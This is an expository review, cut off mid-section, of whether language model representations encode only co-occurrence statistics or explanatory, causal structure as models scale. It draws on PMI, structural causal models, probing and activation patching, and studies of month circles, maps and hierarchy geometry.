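# Correlational and explanatory structure in language model representations as models scale

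## What separates a correlational representation from an explanatory one

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict text. Text contains a lot of information about which things people mention together, such as doctors and nurses, December and skiing, or a falling barometer and a storm. It also contains information about what depends on what, though much of that is indirect. Researchers disagree about whether language models learn to represent these dependencies or only record the associations in finer detail, and about how model size affects this. Most of the direct evidence comes from toy networks and open models with at most 14 billion parameters. These are far smaller than the strongest models of late 2026, so any conclusion about the strongest models is an extrapolation.

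Part of the disagreement is about what words mean. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. We therefore need a few definitions before any experiment can count as evidence for or against a position.

### Prediction, representation and scale

A language model is trained to predict the next token, which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The network receives a stretch of text and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses the input "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the most likely next word should be "Paris". Current models use a design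 called the transformer. An embedding layer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of blocks then revises those vectors, and an attention layer in each block brings in information from earlier tokens, even distant ones.

A representation is the pattern of numbers by which a model encodes a word, a context or a situation. It may be an embedding vector or a set of activations, which are the values the network computes as it processes text. Every language model has representations in this sense, but it is still an open question what kind of information they hold and how the network uses it.

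"Scale" can mean the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts), the amount of training data, or the length of training. A claim that representations change "with scale" is therefore hard to interpret unless the author says which of these varied. All three often increase together between successive commercial models, but experimenters can vary them separately. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), for example, examines how representations become structured during training and treats the effect of model size as a separate question.

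### What a table of co-occurrences contains

The simplest statistic in a body of text is how often two words appear near each other. Raw counts favour common words, so researchers usually compare the count with what chance would produce. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, does this:

PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / ( P(x) P(y) ) ]

Here P(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur together. PMI is zero if x and y are independent and positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, proposed a measure of word association based on PMI. Using base-2 logarithms, they estimated scores from 15 million words of Associated Press news text, including 10.7 for "doctors" and "nurses" and 0.95 for "a" and "doctors".

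PMI is symmetric, because the probability of x occurring with y is the same as the probability of y occurring with x. Church and Hanks, however, kept ordered counts, which are not symmetric. In a larger Associated Press sample, "doctors" came before "nurses" 99 times and after it 10 times. Such differences reflect habits of English word order and, as Church and Hanks remark of their list, sometimes sexism, so they are not evidence that one thing causes the other.

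### Seeing a barometer fall and making it fall

A correlational representation leaves out what causes what. In a standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes from Richard Jeffrey, a drop in air pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and also brings on a storm, but the barometer does not affect the weather.

Some invented numbers make the point exact. Let the air pressure be low with probability 0.2. The barometer falls with probability 0.95 if the pressure is low and 0.05 if it is not. A storm comes with probability 0.7 if the pressure is low and 0.05 if it is not. Once the pressure is settled, the barometer and the storm have no further connection. Then:

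- P(barometer falls) = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23
- P(storm) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18
- P(both) = 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.135

Someone who sees the barometer fall should put the chance of a storm at 0.135 / 0.23, or about 0.59, more than three times the ordinary 0.18. If someone instead forces the mercury down by hand, the chance of a storm stays at 0.18. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the first probability is P(storm | barometer falls) and the second is P(storm | do(barometer falls)). The "do" marks a world intervention, which sets a variable from outside instead of observing its value.

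The two figures differ because a natural fall is evidence about the pressure, while a forced fall is not. After seeing a natural fall, an observer should believe with probability 0.83 that the pressure is low.

The PMI of the two events is the natural logarithm of 0.135 / (0.23 × 0.18), or about 1.18 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and it is the same whichever event comes first. The conditional probabilities do differ, with P(barometer falls | storm) at 0.75 and P(storm | barometer falls) at 0.59, but only because storms are rarer than falls of the barometer. A table of PMI values for every pair of events, however large or precise, cannot record that pressure moves the barometer but the barometer affects neither the pressure nor the storm.

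A structural causal model can represent an intervention. It consists of variables and equations that determine each variable's value from its causes. In the barometer example, one equation sets the pressure from factors outside the model, another sets the mercury from the pressure and the quirks of the instrument, and a third sets the storm from the pressure and whatever else affects the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that one represents an intervention by replacing the chosen variable's equation with the new value and leaving the other equations unchanged. Solving the altered equations gives the result. Forcing the mercury down does not change the storm, because the mercury does not appear in the storm's equation.

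The same equations can also be used to answer a harder kind of question, the counterfactual. For example, if the barometer fell yesterday and a storm came, the storm would still have come had someone held the mercury up. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) places counterfactuals in a hierarchy above association and intervention. An example of an association is that people who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Asking what would happen if a shop doubled the price is a question about intervention, which Pearl holds that purely observational data cannot answer.

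*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that the higher levels of this hierarchy determine the lower ones. All the counterfactual answers together determine the interventional ones, and observation is the case of an intervention that sets no variables. But *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues (2022) that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data leave interventional and counterfactual quantities underdetermined.

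### Three levels of structure

With this in hand, it is possible to say what a representation might contain at three levels.

**Co-occurrence structure** is information about which words or events appear together and how often, but not why. A model with only this information could give 1.18 for the barometer and the storm.

**Latent-variable structure** is an encoding of a hidden quantity that accounts for many co-occurrences at once. The hidden quantity is air pressure in the example, and in real text it can be the time of year. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" appears more often with "August", because the use of both words depends on the season. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that word embeddings arrange the twelve months in a circle, and derives such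 arrangements from co-occurrence statistics.

**Explanatory structure** is an encoding of dependencies between things that still gives correct answers when one dependency changes or when a new task calls for it. If the barometer breaks and no longer responds to pressure, a model with explanatory structure should stop predicting storms from falling mercury but still predict them from falling pressure. It should also be able to use the link between pressure and mercury for other tasks, such as estimating the height of a mountain.

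It is tempting to treat latent-variable structure as explanatory already. After all, the pressure is the real cause of the storm, and a model that encodes the pressure has found it. But encoding a quantity is one thing and encoding its place among the dependencies is another. The barometer numbers fit three different arrangements equally well, and all three contain the pressure:

| What depends on what | Chance of a storm on seeing the barometer fall | Chance of a storm on forcing the barometer down | Chance of a storm on forcing the pressure down |
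|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure moves both barometer and storm | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Barometer moves pressure, pressure moves storm | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Storm moves pressure, pressure moves barometer | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

With suitable probabilities, each arrangement yields the same frequency for every combination of pressure, barometer and storm, so further observation of these three variables would not tell the arrangements apart. Readers can reject two of them only because they already know something about barometers. A model could encode the pressure perfectly and predict every frequency correctly without containing any information about which arrangement is true.

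The same holds for the seasons. If a resort covers an indoor slope with artificial snow in August, people will ski, but it will still be summer. A representation that arranges the months in a circle does not include that fact, although a model could encode it elsewhere.

It may be possible to close this gap in the inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists extra assumptions under which probabilities do determine the dependencies. One set is that the time order of the variables is known and no common cause has been left out, along with some technical conditions. Another is that the relations are linear and the random disturbances are not normally distributed. Text also provides more than frequencies, because people write down what happened first, what they tried and what they believe caused what. A learner with this material may get further than one with only weather station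 readings, but experiments are needed to determine whether language models do.

The term "world model" is used for more than one of these levels. In its full sense, it means an internal encoding of the state of some domain and of how that state changes. Li and colleagues deliberately use a weaker definition, which requires a network to encode only the current state of the world and leaves the effects of actions to future work. A network could meet this definition with latent-variable structure alone, so a report that a model "has a world model" is not necessarily evidence of explanatory structure.

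There is some evidence that language models mistake relatedness for explanation. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) tested whether models can tell when one statement explains another. Models were more likely to accept an explanation when the two statements shared more vocabulary or concepts, whether or not it was correct, and this confusion persisted across the model sizes tested. The paper suggests that a limitation in the architecture may be responsible. That seems a large conclusion to draw from a difference in average similarity of 0.033, the figure for Qwen3-14B when both statements were true. The test also measures models' answers, which are only indirect evidence of what they represent.

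### Dependence without causes

Some explanations are not causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) leaves these to a separate entry, but an account of language models has to include them because the models process so much arithmetic, logic and code.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of correlation without causation. If X, Y and Z are unrelated quantities, then U = X + Y and W = Y + Z will be correlated because both sums contain Y, although neither U nor W causes the other. A model that encodes the two definitions could work out that the correlation would vanish if W were changed to Z alone, but a model that encodes only the correlation could not.

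Addition on a clock face is a similar case, which researchers often use because every part of it is exact. Eight plus seven is three on a twelve-hour clock and five on a ten-hour clock. A network that has memorised the sums for twelve hours has no basis for answering when the number of hours changes, whereas one that encodes the rule and the number of hours separately needs to change only the number. The second network's representation fully meets the definition of explanatory structure, even though it involves no causes.

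### Two questions that share a vocabulary

Researchers use the words "causal" and "explanatory" both when they ask whether a model represents dependencies in the world and when they ask whether some variable inside the model explains the model's own output. It is easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

A correlational representation can produce correct answers without explaining anything about their subject. Budding recounts an example from image recognition, in which Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) examined a network that labelled pictures of horses correctly and found that it was responding to a watermark on every horse picture in the data. The watermark explains the network's output very well but explains nothing about horses. If the researchers had looked only for an internal variable with a causal effect on the answer, they would have found one that recorded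 a spurious correlation.

A network can also contain an accurate representation of the world that it doesn't use. Li and colleagues imagine a network whose activations fall into two parts. One part accurately represents the world, but the rest of the network takes its input only from the other part, so the representation has no influence on anything the network does.

According to *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025), a pattern represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the pattern plays a causal role in that behaviour. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink in stock at the printer's. Someone who navigates with the map uses only the information about the streets, so for that person it represents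 the streets and not the ink. These conditions are stricter than ordinary usage in machine learning, where almost any intermediate pattern counts as a representation, but they leave open whether the pattern represents features of the world or only features of text.

### Reading a model and changing it

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to recover some variable from a model's activations. For instance, they might record the activations for thousands of place names and fit a linear function that returns each place's latitude. The function has to be simple, because a powerful one could compute the variable itself, and its success would then reflect the probe rather than the model. Even a simple probe can mislead, because, as Li and colleagues point out, raw co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear model of such things as gender and the relation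 between countries and capitals. They count a world model as learned only if no comparably simple function could have recovered it from the network's input. A successful probe also doesn't establish that the network uses the variable. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found relations in Qwen3 14B that a probe could often recover but that only weakly controlled the model's predictions.

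*Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (2025) had models of several sizes forecast the motion of three masses joined by springs, and compared their activations with the Lagrangian, a quantity from which physicists derive the equations of motion. The peak correlation rose with model size, but the paper notes that a higher correlation does not establish a stronger causal role in the forecasts.

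Researchers can find out what a model uses by changing its internal activations and watching the output, a method called activation intervention. Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Li and colleagues recount that fixing this unit at zero made the network write negative text, and fixing it at one made it write positive text. The unit therefore controlled the tone of the text, though it did not determine each character.

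Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a more exact version using a small logic circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. One gate compares the first two inputs and another compares the last two, and each gives 1 if its inputs match and 0 otherwise. A final gate compares the two results in the same way. If all four inputs are 0, all three gates give 1. Changing the last input to 1 changes both the second gate and the final output to 0. If the circuit then runs on four zeros again, but with the second gate's value replaced by the 0 from the other run, the output changes to 0 although the inputs are still all 0, so the output depends on that gate. Researchers call this replacement an interchange intervention or, in neural networks, activation patching.

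In a real network, a single unit seldom encodes the whole of the relevant variable. Geiger and colleagues give a small network that carries out the same computation, in which two units jointly encode the value of the first gate, which counts as 1 exactly when the units are equal. An experimenter who changed one unit without accounting for the other could easily misread the result.

Formally, an activation intervention is the do-operation from the barometer example, applied to the network instead of the weather. This shared form is probably one reason people confuse the two questions. Forcing a unit to zero intervenes on the model, so the result is a fact about the model. It is evidence about explanatory structure only if the unit is also related to other variables in the right way, so that changing it changes the answers that should change and no others.

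### Three views

Researchers who accept these distinctions can still disagree about what to expect of larger models. One view is that co-occurrence explains the representations at every size, and a larger model only captures the statistics of text more completely. A second is that better prediction eventually requires explanatory structure, because past some point a model can predict text more accurately only by encoding what produced it. A third is that architecture and data, rather than size, determine whether a model learns explanatory structure, so a network might predict planetary orbits accurately without encoding the law of gravity. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) gives this third view some theoretical support by linking the outcome to the training task, the architecture and a preference for simple functions.

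## The view that co-occurrence explains the representations

Researchers have found patterns inside language models that resemble a calendar, a map or a taxonomy. The same patterns appear in word embeddings, which are trained only on how often pairs of words occur near each other, and in several cases researchers can derive the pattern from a simple assumption about those counts. This is the main argument for the view that co-occurrence explains the representations at every size. If word-pair counts are enough to produce a calendar-like pattern, finding that pattern in a large model is not evidence that the model has learned anything beyond co-occurrence. The view would also explain why models of different sizes and designs have similar geometry, since they all learn from much the same text.

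### From a table of word pairs to a set of vectors

Word2vec, an embedding method from 2013, gives each word a vector and adjusts the vectors as it passes over a text. It moves words that occur near each other closer together and pushes unrelated words apart. Karkada and colleagues build on an earlier result that identifies the table of numbers this procedure approximates. For words i and j, the entry in the table is:

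M\*(i, j) = [ P(i, j) − P(i) P(j) ] / ½ [ P(i, j) + P(i) P(j) ]

The numerator is the pair's actual probability minus its chance probability, and the denominator is the average of the two. An entry is zero for independent words and lies between −2 and 2. It is usually very close to the PMI. The barometer and the storm, with a PMI of 1.18, would have an entry of 1.06.

Training word2vec approximately amounts to finding word vectors whose inner products reproduce the table M\*. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The vectors cannot reproduce the table exactly, because a vocabulary may have 25,000 words while the vectors have only a few hundred dimensions. An eigenvector of M\* is a list of numbers, one for each word, that multiplication by M\* only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues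 account for more of the table. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, the best approximation keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and discards the rest. Each eigenvector kept gives every word one coordinate, equal to the word's entry in the eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue.

Any geometry in the embeddings must therefore come from the counts. If the counts have a simple form, one can work out the geometry without training a network.

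### Why the months form a circle

Take a vocabulary of only the four seasons, and suppose that M\* depends only on how far apart two seasons are. The value is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. Winter's row of the table is then 1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, and the table has four eigenvectors:

| Eigenvalue | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
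| 1.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

As a check, multiplying the second pattern by winter's row gives 1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0 = 0.9, which is 0.9 times winter's entry of 1.

The pattern with eigenvalue 1.9 is the same for every season, but the two patterns with eigenvalue 0.9 distinguish the seasons. After scaling, these two patterns place winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67). These points are equally spaced on a circle, in calendar order. They form a circle because the values depend only on distance and the distances wrap around from autumn to winter.

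Karkada and colleagues call the first of these conditions translation symmetry. They assume that P(i, j) equals P(i) P(j) times a function of the distance between the two words on an underlying scale, such as the time of year. With twelve months, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. The slowest sine and cosine complete one cycle per year and have the largest eigenvalues, so the first two coordinates form a circle. A faster wave bends the circle into a saddle, like the last pattern in the table, which raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn.

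Historical years do not wrap around, since 2020 is not next to 1700. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they no longer fit a whole number of cycles into the range of years, and the first two coordinates trace an open curve. Higher-frequency waves add ripples to this curve. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, a wave with frequency k has amplitude √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²)), where a larger σ means a more gradual fall. Amplitude therefore shrinks as frequency rises, so the ripples are small compared with the overall curve.

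To test the theory, Karkada and colleagues computed embeddings from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. The co-occurrence of two months did depend mainly on the interval between them, and the embeddings followed the predicted curves. The curve for historical years departed from its predicted shape with kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers in unusual detail. They then examined the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters, and found the circle and the rippled curve there too. For the 48 contiguous US states, the main patterns varied slowly across the map, as the theory predicts for places.

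Gemma processes years digit by digit, so years that end in the same digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have similar activations for a reason other than co-occurrence. The derivation applies to word embeddings, but no comparable proof covers transformers. The evidence that it carries over is the resemblance itself, in Gemma 2 2B and, for the states, in a related embedding model with 308 million parameters.

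### What size adds

On this account, size means the number of embedding dimensions, and each added dimension adds the next eigenvector. With the top three eigenvectors, the inner product of winter and spring is 0.475 instead of 0.4, and that of winter and summer is 0.025 instead of 0.1. Adding the fourth eigenvector corrects both. The larger embedding reproduces the table more accurately, but the seasons already lie on a circle in the smaller one.

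The same reasoning explains why a probe can read dates and locations from a model. The slow waves give a rough position and the faster ones refine it. Karkada and colleagues prove a bound on the probe's squared error that shrinks roughly as 1/r for dates and 1/√r for locations, where r is the number of components the probe can use.

This growth in detail is clearer in hierarchies. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) studied the "is a" relation, as in "an owl is a bird" and "a bird is an animal". They found that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with distance in WordNet, a database that links each concept to more general ones. For example, "tree" occurs with "plant" more often than with "organism". They proved that for a regular tree of concepts, co-occurrence that declines with distance produces eigenvectors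 ordered from coarse distinctions to fine ones. In a small taxonomy of organisms, an early eigenvector separates animals from plants. The next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees, and later ones separate daisies from poppies. An embedding with too few dimensions would put daisies and poppies in the same place but still keep both apart from fish.

In a broader test, Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words under each suitable WordNet concept and compared the leading eigenvectors with their predictions. Word2vec embeddings matched the predictions far better than the same vectors with shuffled labels. So did the output vectors of Gemma 2B, which the model uses to score candidate next tokens. These output vectors are a favourable case for a match because each token has only one, regardless of context, as in a word embedding.

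The experiment also bears on a disagreement about why the geometry exists. Park and colleagues had proposed that it serves a function. If the direction that distinguishes birds from other animals is at right angles to the direction for "animal", a model can switch from "bird" to "fish" without disturbing "animal". Nava and Wyart computed vectors from their fitted co-occurrence curve alone and found nearly the same right angles. They conclude that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that co-occurrence is sufficient to produce the geometry. Gemma's training might have produced it for more than one reason. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) investigates when semantic geometry emerges without co-occurrence.

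Anyone who holds this view must also explain why larger models predict text better, and why they improve along such a smooth curve. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, analysed a model that predicts the next word from the current word alone, so it cannot represent a topic or an argument. They limited the width of its embedding and calculated how far its predictions fell short of the best possible word-pair model. Under some conditions, the shortfall shrinks with width along the same form of curve as in real language models, and experiments on two collections of English text closely matched the calculation. Smooth improvement with size is therefore no evidence that larger models represent a new kind of thing. However, the shortfall reaches zero once the embedding is as wide as the number of distinct words in the data. Real language models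 predict much better than any word-pair model can, so this mechanism can explain only part of their improvement with size.

### Facts, places and dates

The behaviour of an earlier generation of models gave the view some support. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) studied BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word. When such a model completes "Barack Obama was born in", it might choose the place that occurs most often with Obama and ignore the word "born". Elazar and colleagues estimated how predictions would change if a different word occurred most often with the subject. They based their estimates on a diagram of assumed causal influences, because retraining models on altered text would have taken too much computation. They included prompts that should break the association, such as "Paris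 is not the capital of".

The estimated effect was 18.5 percentage points for the base version of BERT and 19.8 for the large version. Across four sizes of a related model, ALBERT, it ranged from 14.0 to 16.5 with no clear trend. Untrained networks scored close to zero. On this evidence, co-occurrence determines somewhat less than a fifth of predictions, and its effect is about as large in the larger models as in the smaller ones. The effect varied widely between relations. In a set of 25 BERT models, it was 58 points for capital cities but only 2 for places of birth, the relation in the Obama example. A RoBERTa model that Elazar and colleagues trained themselves scored only 5.8. Its predictions depended more on which answer usually goes with a phrase, whatever the subject. All these estimates assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the counts and the predictions, an assumption that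 Elazar and colleagues acknowledge they could not test.

Probes for places and dates seemed to count against this view. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark ran the names of places, people and events through Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and fitted linear probes to the activations at the last token of each name. The probes predicted coordinates with an R² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) of 0.88 to 0.91, and historical figures' years of death with an R² of 0.79 to 0.84. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models had learned more than superficial statistics. But the 7-billion-parameter model was at the bottom of both ranges, so the larger models gained at most a few hundredths, as one would expect if size only added detail.

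Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, fitted the same kind of probe to word embeddings, using Gurnee and Tegmark's own lists of places and historical figures. Averaging the vectors of the words in each name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Averages of this kind cannot distinguish two towns with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also tried vectors that represent individual Wikipedia articles, each of which belongs to one known place or person and does not change with context. The results for the names that have such a vector were much closer to those for the language models:

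| Representation | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error in location | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe), averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

A high R² is weaker evidence of a map than it seems, because a probe can score well by identifying countries. Guessing the average location of a place's country gives an R² of about 0.96. Within countries, even Llama-2's predictions of latitude had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the truth. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, every representation did worse on that continent than a guess at the mean, whereas a probe that read a true map should have done better.

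Even so, Llama-2's median error was less than a third of that of the article vectors, although the article vectors came with each name already matched to the right place or person, which a language model has to work out. When Barenholtz held out whole historical periods, Llama-2 reached an R² of 0.19 and the article vectors fell to −0.27. This may be a weak sign that Llama-2 has a more general timeline. Barenholtz tested nothing larger than Llama-2-7B, so larger models could still have more map-like representations.

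### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

One of Karkada and colleagues' experiments is awkward for the simplest version of this view. If the circle of months recorded how often the months occur with one another, then removing those co-occurrences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe the experiment as removing every sentence in which two months occur together. In practice they edited M\*, setting every month–month entry to zero, the value for unrelated words. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for the vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors closely matched the entries that the experiment had erased. (They left May out of this analysis because the word has another meaning.)

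The information about the months' order came from the rest of the vocabulary. Many words are seasonal, and each month has its own pattern of association with them. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, even with all the month–month entries at zero. When Karkada and colleagues used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead, the months showed no clear order.

They explain this with a model in which every seasonal word has a favourite time of year:

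P(i | t) = P(i) [ 1 + g(t − tᵢ) ]

Here t is the time of year, tᵢ is the time at which word i is most common, and g is a function that peaks at zero and decreases on both sides. If the season is the only thing that links the words, then the PMI of two words depends only on the gap between the times at which they are most common, so translation symmetry no longer has to be assumed. The seasonal eigenvalues also grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, whereas the deletion changes only 12 × 12 = 144 entries. In a large enough vocabulary, those entries hardly affect the top eigenvectors.

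The edited table contained no co-occurrences between months, so the circle cannot be a record of them. It encodes the time of year, which shows that a method that learns only from word pairs can learn the structure of a latent variable. The information still came from co-occurrences, only less direct ones, so a defender of the view can say that co-occurrence explains the circle. But people who describe language models as recording "mere co-occurrence" usually mean something with less structure than this.

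The experiment also suggests that extra dimensions can do more than add detail. With as many dimensions as words, the embedding could have reproduced the erased entries exactly, as zeros. With only 1,000, it had to use patterns that many words share, and this preserved the circle. Tightly limiting the number of dimensions can therefore make an embedding reflect the hidden quantity more than the raw counts.

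The concession does not extend to dependency or direction, because M\* is symmetric, like PMI. An embedding will put "antibiotic" and "infection" close together because they often occur together, but this does not indicate whether taking an antibiotic makes an infection better or worse. In the seasonal model, time of year influences the choice of words and not the reverse, but Karkada and colleagues supplied that direction themselves, and the embeddings would have the same geometry without it. Language models may still learn the direction from sentences that state it, or they may only recite those sentences.

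### How far word pairs reach into a deep network

An embedding has only one vector for "May" the month and "may" the verb, and that vector lies off the circle of months. In Gemma 2 2B, "May" stays off the circle in every layer when it is the whole prompt, but the distortion fades from layer to layer when the prompt is "The month of the year is May". Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that their theory of word pairs does not explain this.

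Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how much of a network's processing one can reproduce without context. The proportions in which an attention layer draws on earlier tokens normally depend on the passage. Adler and colleagues replaced them with fixed proportions, such as the average attention that "October" pays to "was" across a large body of text. Starting from the input embeddings and using the model's own weights, they predicted each token's average representation in every layer. They then repeated the calculation with proportions from a table of words that occur within five words of each other, and again with each token alone. The scores are cosine similarities, where 1 means that the predicted and true vectors point in the same direction:

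| Source of the attention proportions | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention in the model | 0.907 | 0.830 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.834 | 0.724 |
| None (each token alone) | 0.797 | 0.686 |

Comparing the co-occurrence scores with the bottom row shows that most of their accuracy comes from the input embedding and the trained weights, and that the counts add only about 0.04. Still, the counts come closer to the model's own attention than any other substitute that Adler and colleagues tried on these two models. On Qwen-3-14B, the largest model in the study, the co-occurrence calculation was numerically unstable, so the low score there is little evidence either way. The test is also lenient, because averaging a token's representation over all its contexts removes much of what context contributes.

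In a second experiment, on individual passages, Adler and colleagues tested three Pythia models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, at 19 points in training. For the 1,000 most common tokens, they replaced the attention layers' output with an average that ignores word order. Early in training this made no difference to the models' predictions, even though the models were improving quickly. From about step 128 the replacement made predictions worse, and the effect grew steeply as the models acquired induction, the ability to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The change came after the same amount of training data in all three models, although the largest has 75 times as many parameters as the smallest.

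By the end of training, the larger models predicted text better than the smaller ones, but with the average version in place, all three did about equally well. The larger models' advantage therefore came from processing that depends on context, which a fixed table of word pairs cannot provide. This does not make their representations explanatory, because a model can repeat a surname from earlier in a document without encoding anything about what depends on what.

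A defender of this view could widen "co-occurrence" to mean how often each token follows a whole passage, rather than how often pairs of words appear together. But language models are trained to predict those frequencies, so the claim would then be only that they learn to predict text, which nobody disputes. It would not explain how a model with limited parameters predicts passages it has never seen.

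## The view that better prediction requires explanatory structure

A language model's early gains in prediction come from learning common words, spelling and stock phrases. People who hold this view think these gains run out. They argue that the remaining text is hard to predict because it depends on the things the text is about, so a model that keeps improving must eventually encode those things and how they depend on each other. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a well-known version of this argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it.

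### Why prediction might lead beyond word patterns

The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz give a more detailed argument in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). Writers refer to the Golden Gate Bridge in hundreds of ways and in many languages. A model with a single feature for the bridge can learn once what tends to follow a mention of it, instead of learning this separately for each phrase. Training therefore favours the feature wherever telling this bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge helps to predict later words.

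The same reasoning applies to dependencies between things. The total at the bottom of an invoice depends on the items above it, and most invoices contain a combination of prices that nobody has written down before, so a table of word pairs can't give the total. A model that reliably predicts the last line of new invoices must compute something equivalent to addition.

The barometer is a harder case, because finding the right one of the three arrangements does not lower a model's loss on ordinary weather records. It helps only on passages that a wrong arrangement predicts badly, such as reports of broken barometers, so the conclusion depends on the training text. Beckmann and Queloz accept this when they write that a model will never learn a distinction that never helps it predict the next token. A distinction that helps in one passage out of a million lowers the loss very little, and it competes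 with many improvements that are easier to learn.

### How more text can reveal hidden structure

In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) worked out one way a network can learn hidden variables from surface statistics. They generated artificial sentences from a grammar in which a hidden symbol at the top produces two symbols, each of those produces two more, and so on down to the visible tokens. This is roughly how an English sentence divides into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, which divide into words. Each hidden symbol can produce any of several pairs, which are in effect synonyms, and no two symbols can produce the same pair. The network has to predict the last token of each sentence from all the others.

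One of these grammars has three levels of hidden symbols, 32 symbols at each level and eight synonyms for each symbol, so a sentence has eight tokens. The last token correlates most strongly with its immediate neighbour, because the same hidden symbol produced both. Its correlation with the two tokens before that is weaker, since their nearest common ancestor is one level higher, and its correlation with the first four is weaker still. A learner has to estimate these correlations from a limited number of sentences, and sampling error hides the weak ones. The error shrinks as 1/√P, where P is the number of training sentences. For a grammar that produces pairs, the correlations at level ℓ emerge from the error at about

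P(ℓ) = v m^(2ℓ − 1) / (1 − m/v)

sentences, where v is the number of symbols and m the number of synonyms. Each further level therefore needs m² times as much data, which is 64 times in this grammar. The formulas give these values:

| Highest level the learner can use | Earlier tokens it can use | Training sentences needed | Average number of candidates left for the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
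| None | 0 | – | 32 |
| 1 | 1 | about 340 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 3 | about 22,000 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 7 | about 1.4 million | 1.7 |

A learner can also use the correlations to find the hidden symbols. Once the symbol above a pair of tokens is fixed, the choice of synonym carries no further information about the last token. All eight synonyms of a symbol therefore have the same pattern of correlation with the last token, so a learner can use this pattern to group them, treat each group as a single symbol, and repeat the procedure one level up. Grouping synonyms greatly reduces the data needed. A learner that only counted whole sentences would have to see all of the roughly 67 million sentences the grammar can produce. If the grammar had a fourth level, that learner would need more than 10¹⁵ sentences, while one that groups synonyms would need about 89 million.

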